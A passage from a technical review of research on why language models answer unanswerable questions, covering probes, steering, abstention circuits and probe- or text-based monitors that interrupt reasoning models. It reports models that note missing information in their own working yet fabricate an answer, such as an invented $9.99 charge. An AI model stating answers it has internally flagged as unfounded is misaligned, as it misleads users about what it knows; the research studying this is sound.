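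Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name direction increased refusals, but the known-name direction did not reduce them. Steering can make the models refuse questions about famous people, but the evidence for this in Gemma consists of examples. The near-100% refusal rate is for questions about unknown names, where refusing is appropriate anyway.

Because the features mark familiarity rather than unanswerability, they would probably miss the false premise that Marie Curie won a third Nobel Prize. The experiment shows that an internal signal about a model's own knowledge can affect whether it answers, but it doesn't show that the passage or false-premise signals work the same way.

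### Which components decide between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that affect the decision, rather than a direction. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Before the model wrote anything, they computed

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

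The list of abstention tokens has 17 entries, including "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. If "Bald" scores 7.1 and "Unanswerable" scores 6.8, the margin between them is 0.3 and the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

The final hidden state is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLPs. To find which of these components were important, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them.

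Components whose gates resisted the pressure form what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit, which contains 2% to 12% of each model's components. The paper calls a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" can mislead. Training opens a gate if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether those contributions are positive or negative. Suppose a component adds 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. It helps the model abstain only on unanswerable questions, yet the method would label it commitment-promoting. In the paper's example of the opposite case, a component adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards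 answering on both, but the method labels it abstention-promoting.

Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models abstain much less. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but the naming may explain it. On average, the models switched from abstention to an answer on 31.7% of all questions and switched the other way on only 3.4%. Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on about 62% of the questions and switched to an answer on 60% of all questions, so it almost stopped abstaining.

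The margin's AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. This is good evidence that the models use these components to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The switches alone would be weaker evidence, because a damaged model that starts its reply with a random token will nearly always count as answering.

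The evidence for the abstention-promoting components is less consistent. When they were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering on an average of 17.1% of questions, and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. But two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for the whole difference. In the other eight, the averages were 9.2% and 9.5%. The AUROC fell by 0.03, less than it did after removing random components.

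Nguyen and colleagues also amplified the components' outputs. The table shows averages across the ten models for amplification by up to a factor of 3.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Here the interventions have the effects their names suggest. But each one reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so it changes the models' general willingness to answer more than their ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

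With much stronger amplification, by factors of 10 to 1,000, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the abstention-promoting ones couldn't eliminate overconfident answers. The researchers conclude that the abstention signal is too weak to overcome the push to answer. A simpler possible explanation is that such large factors overwhelm the rest of the hidden state, and the measure counts any nonsense the model then produces as an answer.

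The figures for Qwen 3.5 9B fit this explanation. Amplifying its abstention-promoting components by a factor of 3 reduced the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 12.7% to 6.7%. Amplifying them by a factor of 100 brought the share back to 12.7%.

The paper's account of timing doesn't depend on this amplification. Contributions to the margin build up in favour of answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstains. On those questions, the contributions then turn sharply towards abstention. On questions the model answers overconfidently, they continue to favour answering until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the later reversal is too small to make the model abstain.

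This calculation measures only direct contributions to the final scores. If an early layer detects that the answer is missing and a later layer uses that information, the calculation attributes the entire effect to the later layer. The timing therefore shows when the model's output starts to favour abstention, but the model could have detected the missing answer earlier.

### Whether the best probe is also the best lever

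A direction that works well for detecting a property may work poorly for changing it. Suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects both answerability and passage length, and the second reflects only length. If passages are equally long for answerable and unanswerable questions, the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length.

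If the model's reply depends only on the first number, a unit-length push along the mean difference raises that number by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe direction raises it by only 0.71. The rest of the probe push changes the second number, which doesn't affect the reply. But if later layers subtract the second number from the first and the reply depends on the result, the probe direction has the larger effect, 1.41 compared with 1. So we have to test which direction affects the reply more.

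Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared directions ranging from probes that adjust strongly for variation within each class to the mean difference, with side effects held equal. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering.

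For truthfulness, steering along a direction at or near the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe and the mean difference steered about equally well, and directions between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

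The direction that best predicts a property is therefore not generally the one that changes the model's behaviour most. If steering with a trained probe's weights fails, that is weak evidence that the signal doesn't affect what the model says, because another direction for the same property might have worked.

The test closest to unanswerability used PopQA, a set of factual questions that all have answers. The researchers recorded each model's main answer and five more samples, allowing "I don't know" as a reply. They computed an "unknown" direction from questions on which none of the six replies was correct. The difference between directions that detect a concept and directions that change the model's behavior was less clear for this concept. In Llama, steering with the probe direction increased abstention on uncertain errors by 32 percentage points, compared with 44 for the mean difference,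 but the two had similar effects in Qwen (28 and 30) and Gemma (18 each).

The next table shows how much steering increased abstention, in percentage points. An error is "uncertain" if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of the five samples and "confident" if it did so in at least four. For both kinds of error, none of the six replies was correct.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Correct answers |
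|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +7 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +9 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma | +18 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The "unknown" direction had a much larger effect on uncertain errors than a random direction with the same side effect, so it does more than disrupt the model generally. But like the direction of Lavi and colleagues, it may represent the tendency to decline rather than the lack of knowledge. The model declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the direction mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

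Steering also had little effect on confident errors, which most resemble overconfident answers to unanswerable questions. The change to the hidden state was small, at most about a tenth of its length. A larger change would probably have affected more of these errors, but it would also have made the model withdraw more correct answers. Even at this strength, steering made Llama withdraw 7% of its correct answers and only 5% of its confident errors.

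## Locating the gap between the internal signal and the answer

Steering can make a model abstain, but it doesn't explain why the signal already in the hidden states so often fails to do so. Math problems are useful for studying this because there is an objective test of whether they are answerable. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) count a problem as answerable if its conditions allow exactly one answer. "Pens cost 2 dollars each. How much did Ana pay for hers?" is unanswerable because she could have paid 2 dollars, 4 dollars, 6 dollars and so on. A problem with contradictory conditions is also unanswerable because no answer satisfies them all.

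Most of this research uses reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. Researchers can look for the gap in this written reasoning too, because a model can write that a number is missing and then answer anyway.

### Two ways of failing to abstain

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* examines five reasoning models on SUM. The prompt included instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

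The researchers sorted the replies to unanswerable problems into three types. In a correct abstention, the model replies "I don't know" or explains why the problem has no answer. In a "hallucinated answer", it makes up the missing information. One model calculated the savings on an appliance by inventing a handling charge of $9.99. In "cognitive fixation", the model is still reasoning when it reaches the 10,000-token limit. One model, given a problem that used an undefined operation to combine numbers, wrote that information might be missing and raised the question of whether the operation was associative, but reached the limit before finishing.

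| Model | Abstained | Hallucinated answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Of the models' failures, only the hallucinated answers are overconfident. On SUM, 60% to 69% of each model's failures were replies that ran out of tokens before finishing. Some of these failures may be due to the problems' difficulty, since SUM draws largely on math competitions and the paper doesn't report how often the models also ran out of tokens on answerable problems. On UMWP's easier word problems, most of each model's failures were hallucinated answers.

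### Interrupting the model before it fails

The researchers tested whether the models had detected that a question was unanswerable before they failed on it. They interrupted the models' reasoning at the word "wait" in unfinished replies and at paragraph breaks in hallucinated answers. Each time, they asked for an immediate final answer and, separately, for an explanation of why the question was unanswerable.

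In more than half of the unfinished replies, the model could answer "I don't know" at a stopping point. The share was smaller for hallucinated answers but still substantial, and it rose with model size. In a high proportion of both kinds of failure, the models could also explain what was wrong.

The explanations are weak evidence that the models had already detected the flaw. Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, so the model could be looking for the flaw for the first time. We would need to know how often the same request makes a model invent a flaw in an answerable problem, but the paper doesn't report this.

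The request for an immediate answer is less leading, although a long reply gives the model many chances to say "I don't know". As a rough control for this, accuracy on answerable SUM problems fell by only 1 to 6 points when the researchers used an early "I don't know" to trigger a warning that information might be missing. The models therefore probably didn't give that reply indiscriminately, but the drop could also have been small because they ignored some unnecessary warnings.

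### Why a probe might improve as the reasoning continues

The researchers also trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of SUM problems. Each probe took as input the output of an attention module, before the model adds it to the hidden state. They sampled this output at 1,000 random tokens in the working for each problem. To classify a new problem partway through, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily and passed 0.8 by the end for most models. Over the full working, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, although they trained the probes only on SUM.

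The probes flagged more than half of the unanswerable problems on which the models did not abstain. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced test set means that the probe flagged at least 69% of the unanswerable problems. The model abstained on 17%, so even if the probe flagged all of those, it also flagged at least 63% of the unanswerable problems on which the model did not abstain. The same calculation for the other four models gives lower bounds of 51% to 65%.

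It is less clear why accuracy rises, but averaging may be one reason. Suppose the probe's prediction at each token averages 0.6 for unanswerable problems and 0.4 for answerable ones, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. The prediction at a single token would then give the right label 69% of the time, while the average over four tokens would give it 84% of the time if their errors were independent. Accuracy would rise even if no token were more informative than the one before.

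A more serious concern is that SUM's pairs control the wording of the questions but not the visible working that the model writes next. Once a model has written that an operation is undefined, a probe can succeed by detecting that sentence. The model may write such a sentence early. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their working to identify the missing information.

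A fair baseline would be a classifier that is given the same working up to the same point, but not the model's internal numbers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* doesn't include one, but Gu and colleagues give an idea of how well such a classifier might do. They used a language model to judge whether the model being tested had recognised in its working that information was missing. The problems were mostly mathematical, with some from history, science and medicine. The table shows the results for unanswerable problems.

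| Outcome | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noted the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noted the gap but didn't abstain | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Didn't note the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

If the judge never raised a false alarm on answerable problems, it would classify 73% to 76% of a balanced set correctly. That is below the probes' final accuracy for most models, but the problems and prompts differ. A trained text classifier could also use weaker clues, such as how often the model writes "wait". The visible working could therefore account for much of the probes' accuracy late in the reasoning.

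When the probe's prediction crossed the threshold for "unanswerable", the researchers also asked the model for an immediate answer. On SUM, the five models replied "I don't know" 30%, 25%, 48%, 48% and 58% of the time, in the order of the table of response types. These rates are at most 13 percentage points above the models' final abstention rates. So the models often didn't abstain even when the probe had flagged a problem. Perhaps the probe detected something that the models had not yet concluded.

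### Separate probes for solvability and the verdict

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on each of seven models. Their "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and their "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model treats it as unsolvable in its reply. "Solvability probe" and "verdict probe" describe the labels more neutrally.

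The problems came from ReliableMath, which has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants with a condition removed or a contradiction added. A language model labelled each reply's verdict by whether the reply mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 replies, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. Each probe used the hidden states at 20 evenly spaced tokens of a reply. For the reasoning models, marked with an asterisk, the results in the table come only from the final response, after the working.

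| Model | Cosine between the directions | AUROC, solvability | AUROC, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.380 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.473 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking* | 0.504 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking* | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.647 | 0.824 | 0.850 |

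The verdict probe did better in every model, which is unsurprising because it reads states from the reply that contains the verdict. The cosines between the probes' directions correspond to angles of 50 to 75 degrees, so the directions are different but partly aligned.

The solvability and verdict probes could have different directions even if the model doesn't represent what it knows separately from what it says. Suppose the model has one internal signal for missing information, and another part of its hidden state records words the model has already written, such as "unsolvable". The solvability probe would rely mostly on the signal, while the verdict probe would also use the record of those words, so their directions would differ.

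#### What the "knowledge" label measures

The solvability probe's label comes from the dataset, not from the model. Xiros and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the model's knowledge.

An example from Xiros and colleagues shows how the proxy can mislead. The problem is to count the license plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The solvability probe's score was +0.72 (unsolvable), and the verdict probe's was −2.59 (solvable). They conclude that the model detected the contradiction internally but didn't express it.

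If +0.72 is the input to the sigmoid, as is usual for logistic regression, it corresponds to a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable. But 81% of the training data came from unsolvable problems, so unless the training reweighted the classes, a probe that had learned nothing would assign every problem a probability of about 81%. The score would then mean that the probe gave this problem a lower-than-average probability of being unsolvable. The label is also debatable, because we could say that exactly zero plates meet contradictory conditions.

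The prompts may also have raised the solvability probe's score. Xiros and colleagues combined data from several prompts, including one they used only with unsolvable problems. In that prompt, they told the model that the problem was probably unsolvable because of a contradiction or missing information. If a fifth of the replies to unsolvable problems came from this prompt, a probe that detected only the prompt would get an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 0.6. That is close to Llama's 0.655, but it can't explain the Qwen models' much higher scores.

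#### What changes when a model invents an answer

On unsolvable problems, Xiros and colleagues compared replies in which the model abstained with replies in which it fabricated a solution. The verdict probe's scores differed more between the two groups than the solvability probe's did. They conclude that when the model fabricates, what changes is mainly what it says, while its knowledge of whether the problem is solvable stays more stable.

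The labels favour this result because the verdict probe was trained to separate abstentions from attempted solutions, while the solvability probe was trained to label both groups "unsolvable". We would therefore expect the verdict scores to differ more between the two groups than the solvability scores, even if fabrication always came from a failure to notice the flaw. A fairer comparison would be to train the solvability probe only on problems that the model judged correctly, then test it on fabricated replies, much as Wagner did with wrong answers on SelfAware.

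The two probes' scores also correlated less strongly in fabricated replies (0.25 to 0.64) than in abstentions (0.47 to 0.75). The labels don't directly produce this difference, but abstentions usually include a statement that something is wrong, which could move both scores together.

#### How prompts affect the two probes

Telling the models that a problem might be unsolvable made them abstain on many more unsolvable problems, while abstention on solvable ones stayed low. When the prompt said that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the verdict probe's prediction changed on 39% to 64% of the unsolvable problems, depending on the model, and the solvability probe's prediction changed on 15% to 30%.

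This fits the 2023 experiment, in which a hint greatly increased abstention while the probes' scores barely changed. But 81% of the problems in the solvability probe's training data were unsolvable, so the probe probably classified most of these problems as unsolvable under the plain prompt too, which left less room for its predictions to change under the new one.

Over the course of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning, the solvability probe performed better than chance from the start and changed little, while the verdict probe started lower and improved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports rising accuracy for the same model, but it averages predictions over all previous tokens. The solvability probe's flat curve supports the suspicion that averaging contributed to that rise. Its early performance also suggests that some information about solvability is available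 before the model has written much, although the unsolvable problems had their own prompt, which could also produce an early signal.

### When changing the signal has no effect

Xiros and colleagues added the solvability direction, the verdict direction, or a combination of both to the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This made the model abstain more often on both unsolvable and solvable problems. At high strengths, the verdict and combined directions raised abstention on solvable problems from 1% to about 60–80%. When they steered only at tokens where the solvability probe's prediction was above 0.5, the model still abstained more often on unsolvable problems but rarely abstained on solvable ones. They found the same in Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

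The gain in selectivity comes from the probe's decision about when to steer, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses the solvability signal. The solvability and verdict directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.473 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so adding one unit of the solvability direction also moves the state 0.47 units along the verdict direction. That movement could cause the extra abstentions.

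In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, the same interventions changed the probes' scores but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the directions don't cause abstention in these models. The models may still use information about answerability in some other form, since Sadeghi and Becker found that a good probe's weights are often a poor direction for steering.

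*Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey et al., 2025) reports a similar null result for what it calls a model's "solvability belief". The label records whether the model itself solved the problem, so the probes predict correctness, not answerability. The study tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B on 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, matched for topic and length. The probes were right 70% to 75% of the time, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did no better.

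They then added the probe's weight vector to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On difficult math problems that the model had failed, the probe's estimate of the model's chance of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model's accuracy stayed at 8.4%. In the reverse test, on problems the model had solved, the estimate fell from 0.94 to 0.05, while accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. Logic, coding and planning problems showed the same pattern.

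Adding a positive multiple of w to a state always raises w·h, and therefore the probe's estimate, whether or not anything else in the model changes. The unchanged accuracy is unsurprising, because believing that a hard problem is solvable doesn't provide a method for solving it. Testing whether this signal affects the decision to answer would have required giving the model a way to decline and measuring how often it did, but the researchers didn't measure abstention.

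Sanyal and colleagues explain the null result with a difference in geometry. They measured how many dimensions the states effectively use with the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The ratio was 34 to 44 for states before the answer and 16 to 18 for states during the reasoning. They infer that a complex assessment system feeds a simpler execution system, which a small push along one direction cannot redirect.

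But a drop in dimensionality doesn't show which information is lost. If 16 of 40 directions affect the later reasoning, the model's assessment could be among them. The geometry is compatible with the assessment having no effect on that reasoning, but it doesn't explain why this would happen.

### Weighing the explanations

The clearest evidence that models are biased towards answering comes from problems where the model recognises in its working that something is missing. Gu and colleagues found that these cases account for 33% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's failures to abstain and 40% of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's. The judge may have counted some passing doubts as recognition, but in many of these cases the model wrote down the reason to abstain and still gave an answer.

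A prompt can make models more likely to abstain when they detect that information is missing. Gu and colleagues told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information. With this prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 57% of cases, up from 45%. When it detected the gap, it abstained 93% of the time, up from 41%. Its overall abstention rate rose from 19% to 53%, whereas the higher detection rate alone would have raised it only to 23%. In the Qwen model, the overall rate rose from 21% to 66%, compared with 29% from better detection alone.

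Training could easily create such a bias. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses fully specified questions and rewards the correct answer, so abstention never earns a reward. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered, than ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning training, but the versions can differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while Meta tuned the Llama model used for comparison.

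The decision may also depend on how the model words its reasoning. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence of confidence or doubt to otherwise fixed reasoning changed how often models answered directly instead of delegating to a tool. In open-weight models, the median difference between the two insertions was about 21 percentage points. The changes occurred on the right problems only slightly more often than they would have by chance. This experiment concerned delegation, but a model that writes "let's assume" after detecting a gap in the question might be similarly affected by its own wording.

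A weak signal could produce many of the same failures. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, the models gave "I don't know" less often and with lower confidence at stopping points in replies that later failed than in replies that ended in abstention. The researchers conclude that the models often recognise the problem but lack the confidence to act. The lower frequency is partly expected, since replies that end in abstention should include more abstentions along the way.

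Comparing the signal on answerable and unanswerable problems can show whether the signal is weak or the threshold for abstaining is too high. Suppose a model abstains when its signal exceeds 6, and the signal averages 5 on the unanswerable problems it answers. If the signal averages 4.5 on answerable problems, it is weak, and lowering the threshold would make the model abstain on many of those too. If it averages 1, the signal is strong enough and the threshold is too high. The prompt used by Gu and colleagues made the models decline only 0.4% and 1.2% of answerable problems, although correct answers fell by about 3 points. This suggests that the threshold was too high, at least for the problems on which the prompt worked. However, the prompt might also have strengthened the signal by making the models check for missing information.

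Neither account is well supported for the 47% to 55% of unanswerable problems on which the model's working never noted the gap. On these problems, the probe may compute something that the model doesn't. Suppose one number in the hidden state records how many quantities a calculation needs, and another records how many the problem supplies. A problem that needs three quantities but supplies two has the state (3, 2), and a complete one has (3, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, giving 1 and 0, so it separates the two problems perfectly even though the model never did this subtraction.

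Researchers could test this possibility on overconfident answers whose written working never mentions missing information. If a classifier given the written working fails on these cases and the probe still succeeds, the hidden states contain information that isn't apparent in the text. Researchers could then strengthen the signal on the same problems to test whether the model can use it. If the model began to identify the missing quantity, rather than just writing "I don't know", the change would be hard to explain by the probe's arithmetic alone.

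## Using the signal to make a model abstain

A developer can use a probe without knowing why the model answers questions that the probe flags. A gate is a rule that uses the probe's score to determine whether the model answers, abstains or asks for more information. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

### Building a gate

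The developer first converts the probe's raw score s into a probability. A common method, Platt scaling, uses

p = sigmoid(a × s + c)

and fits the numbers a and c on labelled questions that the probe didn't train on. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the questions that get 0.7 are unanswerable. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the questions doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either.

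The next step is to choose a threshold, again on held-out questions. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If an overconfident answer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention, abstaining is better when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2, where p is the probability that the question is unanswerable.

The developer must also decide how the model responds to flagged questions. A fixed refusal is simplest, but the model should ask a clarifying question when a number is missing and correct any false premise.

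Finally, the developer measures the results. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines two standard measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the average error on those questions. A gate can reduce selective risk just by declining almost every question, so the developer should also count the correct answers it withholds and the extra tokens or user replies it requires.

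### When unanswerable questions are rare

In most of the test sets in this research, about half the questions are unanswerable, but a real system may get a much smaller share. Suppose 10% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and a gate catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the answerable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Answerable | 135 | 765 | 900 |
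| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 questions the gate flags, or 39%, are unanswerable. On a balanced test set, about 85% of the questions it flags would be unanswerable.

If the model would have answered 80% of the 135 wrongly flagged questions correctly, a gate that refuses every flagged question would withhold 108 correct answers to prevent at most 85 overconfident ones. That could still be worthwhile in medicine, but probably not in a trivia game. If the gate instead makes the model search for another document, the false alarms may cause only a short delay.

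The calibration also has to change. If a developer fits Platt scaling on a balanced set and then deploys the gate where 10% of questions are unanswerable, they should divide the odds for each question by nine. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then means a 50% chance that the question is unanswerable, and a score of 0.5 means a 10% chance.

### Interrupting a reasoning model

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses its probe while the model is still reasoning. At the end of each segment, such as when the model writes "wait", the method checks the running average of the probe's predictions. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method inserts a warning that information may be missing, with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depends on something undefined. The method also ends the reasoning early so that the model doesn't continue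 until it runs out of tokens.

The table shows the results on SUM's 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable math problems.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems | Tokens per unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 5,088 → 2,419 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 4,878 → 2,247 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 3,820 → 2,621 |
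| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 4,411 → 2,912 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 3,713 → 2,311 |

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this amounts to 125 more correct abstentions and three fewer correct answers. The trade would still be good if only 10% of the problems were unanswerable. Most of the new abstentions also seem well founded, since the model gave the right reason for 87% of its abstentions with the method and 85% without it.

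The inserted instruction matters a great deal. With early stopping alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26% of the unanswerable problems, and its share of invented answers rose from 28% to 33%. With the instruction alone, it abstained on 43%.

It is harder to tell how much the probe contributes. The paper doesn't test putting the same strict instruction in every problem, or at random points. It compares the probe with the monitor that intervenes after an early "I don't know". On SUM, the probe led to more abstentions than this monitor in all five models, by 4 to 32 percentage points, and slightly higher accuracy on answerable problems. On UMWP's easier problems, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with the monitor than with the probe (91% compared with 87%), but its accuracy on answerable problems was lower (90% compared with 94%).

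### A monitor that reads only the text

An outside model can also monitor the reasoning without access to hidden states. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial model called Jev, which returns the probability that a statement about a text is true. About every 256 tokens, Jev assessed whether the reasoning had identified missing or contradictory information but still continued toward a definite answer.

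The system converts each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total first becomes positive, the system inserts a reminder to check the problem and resets the total. If the total then reaches a second threshold, the system ends the reasoning and fills in "I don't know".

In one problem, someone cuts a 20-meter pole into many pieces, which leaves it 30% shorter, and the question is how long the longest piece is. After the reminder, R1-Distill-Llama-8B decided that "many" meant two. Jev's next two probabilities were 0.87 and 0.90, which add 1.90 and 2.20 to the total. Their sum, 4.10, exceeded the threshold of 3, so the system took over after 1,189 tokens. Without the system, the model used all 32,768 tokens it was allowed and never answered.

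Qian and colleagues compared SOMA with the earlier probe method, the system prompt from *AbstentionBench*, and a method that stopped the reasoning when words expressing uncertainty became unusually frequent. Each cell gives the abstention rate on unanswerable problems, followed by the rate on answerable ones, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, SUM | Qwen3-8B, UMWP | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SUM | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, UMWP |
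|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 / 3 | 81 / 2 | 28 / 1 | 48 / 3 |
| *AbstentionBench* prompt | 79 / 17 | 85 / 3 | 50 / 4 | 55 / 5 |
| Uncertainty words | 80 / 10 | 91 / 8 | 60 / 5 | 66 / 5 |
| Probe | 83 / 6 | 90 / 4 | 71 / 4 | 64 / 5 |
| SOMA | 87 / 11 | 88 / 6 | 70 / 7 | 49 / 3 |

The comparison largely confirms the earlier results for the probe. Qian and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens instead of 10,000, which probably helps explain why R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better without any intervention than it had in the original study. The probe method still raised the model's abstention rate on SUM by 43 points, almost as much as the 44 points reported originally.

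SOMA had the highest abstention rate for Qwen3-8B on SUM, but it also declined more answerable problems. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 problems were unanswerable, SOMA would abstain correctly on 87 and unnecessarily on 99, while the probe would abstain correctly on 83 and unnecessarily on 54. SOMA's reported token savings also don't account for its calls to Jev.

The text contains much of the information that the probe uses. Even counting uncertainty words worked slightly better than the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on UMWP, where SOMA had almost no effect. SOMA's statement requires the model to have detected the problem, so it may miss cases where the model silently invents a number. But the methods also intervene differently, so the table doesn't isolate how well they detect unanswerable questions.

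### Checking premises only when the probe flags them

Wagner used a gate to choose between two prompts instead of forcing the model to abstain. He tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, all held out from the probe's training. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer, while the challenge prompt also told the model to point out any false assumption.

| When the model got the challenge prompt | False premises it challenged | Sound premises it challenged |
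|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| On the 35% flagged by the probe | 42% | 14% |

When told to look for false premises, the model often challenged sound ones. For example, it wrongly stated that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. With the challenge prompt alone, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones, so the prompt didn't help distinguish the two. With the probe, the rates fell to 41% and 16%, which made the challenges more selective but meant that the model missed more false premises.

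In Wagner's results, the probe improves the precision of the challenges, but by less than the rough tripling he claims. In the balanced test, 56% of Llama's challenges were to false premises when it got the challenge prompt on every question, compared with 75% when the probe chose which questions got the prompt. The ratio of justified to unjustified challenges slightly more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3. At CREPE's natural rate of about one false premise in four questions, precision would rise from 30% to 50%.

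A model can be right to challenge a false premise and still give a wrong correction. An automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. The true share could be higher because the check misses some valid paraphrases. If the 53% rate also applied to the questions the probe selected, about 22% of all false premises would get a confirmed correction.

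### Separate limits for two kinds of error

A single error rate doesn't show whether a system is answering unanswerable questions or giving wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner therefore set a limit for each. The system could answer at most 15% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and keep at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions. He defined coverage as the share of the model's correct answers that the system keeps.

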